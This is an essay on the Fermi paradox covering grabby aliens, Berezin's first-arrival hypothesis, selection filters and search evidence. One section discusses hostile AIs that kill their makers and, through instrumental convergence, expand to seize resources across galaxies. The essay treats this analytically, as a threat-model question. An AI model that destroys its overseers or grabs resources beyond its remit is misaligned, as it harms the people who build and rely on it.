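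It is far from obvious that aggressive civilisations are more likely to expand. Hanson knows of no correlation between a tendency to fight and a tendency to settle new places, after allowing for powerful groups temporarily doing more of both. If half the survivors of each type expanded, there would be 25 restrained expanders and two or three aggressive ones. Sagan and Newman would then be right that most expanding civilisations were peaceful, but this peacefulness wouldn't explain the silence, because there would be even more expanders to see.

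The survival rates are just as uncertain, and they depend on how soon a civilisation can settle other planets. If an aggressive civilisation has a 1% chance of destroying itself each year until then, about 13% of such civilisations survive a wait of 200 years, but only 0.7% survive 500. Rapid technological progress after a singularity might let a larger share of them survive by shortening this wait, unless it also made their weapons more dangerous.

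### Grabby aliens

The three-parameter grabby aliens model by Hanson and colleagues covers only "grabby" civilisations, which expand at a constant speed, visibly change their territory, and don't die out unless another civilisation displaces them. Perhaps only a tiny fraction of civilisations ever become grabby, but those few could have a vastly disproportionate effect on the universe.

- *How steeply the chance of a new civilisation rises with time.* This depends on the number of hard steps. If there are six, a region is $2^6$, or 64, times as likely to have produced a grabby civilisation by the time the universe is twice as old. Hanson and colleagues take six as their middle estimate, and consider anything from three to twelve plausible.
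- *How often such civilisations appear.* They estimate this from humanity's own date, on the assumption that we might soon become grabby ourselves and that our date is typical of those that do.
- *How fast they expand.* They estimate more than half the speed of light, because we don't see any in the sky.

The last estimate makes sense because slow expansion gives observers plenty of warning. If we ignore the expansion of the universe, settlers who spread from a billion light years away at half the speed of light arrive a billion years after the first light from their expansion. At 90% of the speed of light, they arrive only about 110 million years after it. Fast settlers therefore arrive soon after they become visible, so most civilisations that still have room to develop see an empty sky.

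The model also explains why humans seem to have appeared so early. Some small stars will last about 2,000 times as long as the Sun. If planets around them can support life and several hard steps are necessary, more than 99% of civilisations should appear after today. But if grabby civilisations will soon fill the universe, any civilisation that develops independently must do so before they reach it. Hanson and colleagues estimate that grabby civilisations already control 40–50% of the universe's volume, and that our descendants could meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years. Each would eventually control between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies.

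Quiet civilisations would be hard to find even if they greatly outnumbered the grabby ones. With the middle estimate of six hard steps, quiet civilisations would have to outnumber grabby ones by more than 10,000 to one for us to expect that even one other had ever existed in our galaxy. To expect one to be active there now, the ratio would have to exceed 10 million to one, assuming that quiet civilisations last a million years. At that ratio, if humanity is a typical quiet civilisation, its chance of becoming grabby would be less than one in 10 million.

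These figures are precise only if the model's assumptions hold. The model takes its timing from the hard steps that Mills and colleagues dispute, and it estimates how common grabby civilisations are from a single date, that of humanity's appearance. We can also learn very little from it about their character because, like Hanson's frontier model, it doesn't depend on the settlers' motives. It works equally well whether two grabby civilisations fight when they meet or keep a peaceful border.

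### The first to arrive

In *"First in, last out" solution to the Fermi Paradox*, Berezin (2018) proposes a bleaker explanation, in which the first civilisation to achieve interstellar travel destroys all the others as it expands. It doesn't have to be hostile to do this, just as a construction crew may demolish an anthill because nobody has a reason to protect it. Even if the civilisation's members were careful, their self-copying probes might still destroy others.

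Since nobody has demolished Earth, he concludes that we are probably the first to arrive and will probably be the last to leave. He describes his prediction as worse than extinction because it means our descendants would destroy everyone else, and he hopes he is wrong.

Observers can only exist where no such expansion has yet arrived, but they aren't necessarily the first civilisation. Suppose a new civilisation in our galaxy becomes capable of interstellar travel every 100 million years on average. If the first one fills the galaxy in 100,000 years, another has only about a 0.1% chance of reaching that stage before then. If its ships are slow and it needs 100 million years, we would expect one other to reach that stage before it finishes.

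Berezin also says that his solution doesn't require life to be rare. That is hard to reconcile with how late we appeared. If civilisations had been possible for five billion years and one arose every 100 million years on average, the first would almost certainly have appeared long ago, probably within the first 100 million years or so. The grabby aliens model avoids this difficulty because, in that model, the chance of a civilisation arising is tiny at first and rises steeply.

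### Could selection itself be the filter?

Selection could produce a late filter if it favoured traits that destroyed whole civilisations before they could spread. For example, countries might gain an advantage over their rivals by building more dangerous weapons, until an accident killed everyone. Selection does little to prevent this, just as it does little to discourage doomsday weapons. But once a civilisation occupies many star systems, the others can survive a disaster in one of them and resettle it. Selection can therefore explain the silence in this way only if such disasters nearly always happen before civilisations spread to other stars.

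The outcomes Bostrom fears explain much less. Mindless modules and joyless workers would still need matter and energy, and those that spread to new stars would outnumber those that stayed at home. From a distance, their civilisation might look much like a happy one. Locusts would probably be even easier to notice, since they would use everything that helped them move faster.

A civilisation might also stay at home because it feared selection. Hanson, like Bostrom, thinks only a strong world government could stop selection, and he adds that it would have to control even the spread of ideas. Such a government might forbid interstellar colonies because they would be hard to control. This late filter wouldn't involve a catastrophe, and the galaxy could contain many old, comfortable civilisations, each under a singleton that never let anyone leave.

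This would explain the silence only if nearly every civilisation formed such a government before its first settlers left, and if the ban lasted. To have a 99.9% chance of lasting a billion years, the ban could have a yearly risk of failure of no more than about one in a trillion. A single escape could start a visible expansion. Hanson considers a version in which the first civilisation to expand imposes its preference for untouched nature on all the others, but he thinks this would probably require faster-than-light travel.

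### Why hostile AI explains silence poorly

The LessWrong Wiki's *Great Filter* lists artificial general intelligence, nuclear bombs and biotechnology among the dangers that might lie ahead of us. If civilisations usually built AIs that killed them, we should still see the AIs. If Bostrom is right about instrumental convergence, most such AIs would seek matter and energy from other stars. Berezin gives a rogue AI as an example of something that could fill a cluster of galaxies with copies of itself.

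Hanson makes a similar point about probes that search for other life and destroy it. If colonies took few resources to build, the probes should build them too, since colonies would produce more probes and deny resources to rivals. Even an AI whose only goal was to kill would therefore have a reason to expand.

For AI to be the filter, nearly all hostile AIs would have to destroy their makers and then stop working or never expand into space. If AIs destroyed 1,000 civilisations and only 1% of those AIs expanded, there would still be ten expansions. An AI might stop working because it depended on power stations that it couldn't maintain, or because it was only a weapon in a war that destroyed it too. It could also have a goal that it could achieve on one planet, though even then it might want distant resources for defence. None of these exceptions seems common enough to explain why we see no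 alien activity.

An empty sky doesn't show that AI is safe. Suppose that half of all civilisations build AIs that kill them and expand, and half build AIs that help them to expand. The sky would look equally full if 90% built the deadly kind, so we can't infer the proportion from how empty it is. If the filter lies in the origin of life, almost nobody has ever built an AI, and the empty sky gives us no evidence about how such attempts usually end.

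### Evidence about visible expansion

Searches so far can rule out only certain kinds of activity. One survey of 100,000 galaxies, cited by Sandberg and colleagues, found none in which a civilisation uses more than 85% of the starlight. That is evidence against the most conspicuous kind of expansion, but the survey would have missed a civilisation that used 1% of the light. Radio leakage like ours is even harder to find, because estimates suggest that others could detect it from only about 60 light years away.

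*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that machines might spread widely without visibly transforming galaxies. The absence of obviously transformed galaxies would then be weak evidence of how far the machines had spread. One test it mentions is to look for alien artefacts in photographs of the Moon. Hanson and colleagues also consider that astronomers may have overlooked subtle differences in settled regions. If so, careful searches might find the borders of those regions as long circular arcs in the sky.

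The possibility that all advanced civilisations are hard to see limits how much we can learn from further silence. Suppose a crowded universe and an empty one seem equally likely at first, but there is a 30% chance that any crowded universe would look empty to us. The probability of a crowded universe then never falls below about 23%, however many stars we search without success. Only new kinds of search, or better reasons to expect visible changes, can reduce it further.

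We can infer the character of other civilisations from their silence only if we already know how character affects visibility. Suppose we start with even odds that advanced civilisations are peaceful or aggressive. If both kinds are equally likely to be visible, an empty sky leaves those odds unchanged. If a universe of peaceful civilisations has a 90% chance of looking empty and a universe of aggressive ones has only a 10% chance, an empty sky shifts the odds to nine to one in favour of peace. The dark forest argument reverses this assumption, because in it aggressive civilisations hide. Swapping the two percentages would make the odds nine to one in favour of aggression.
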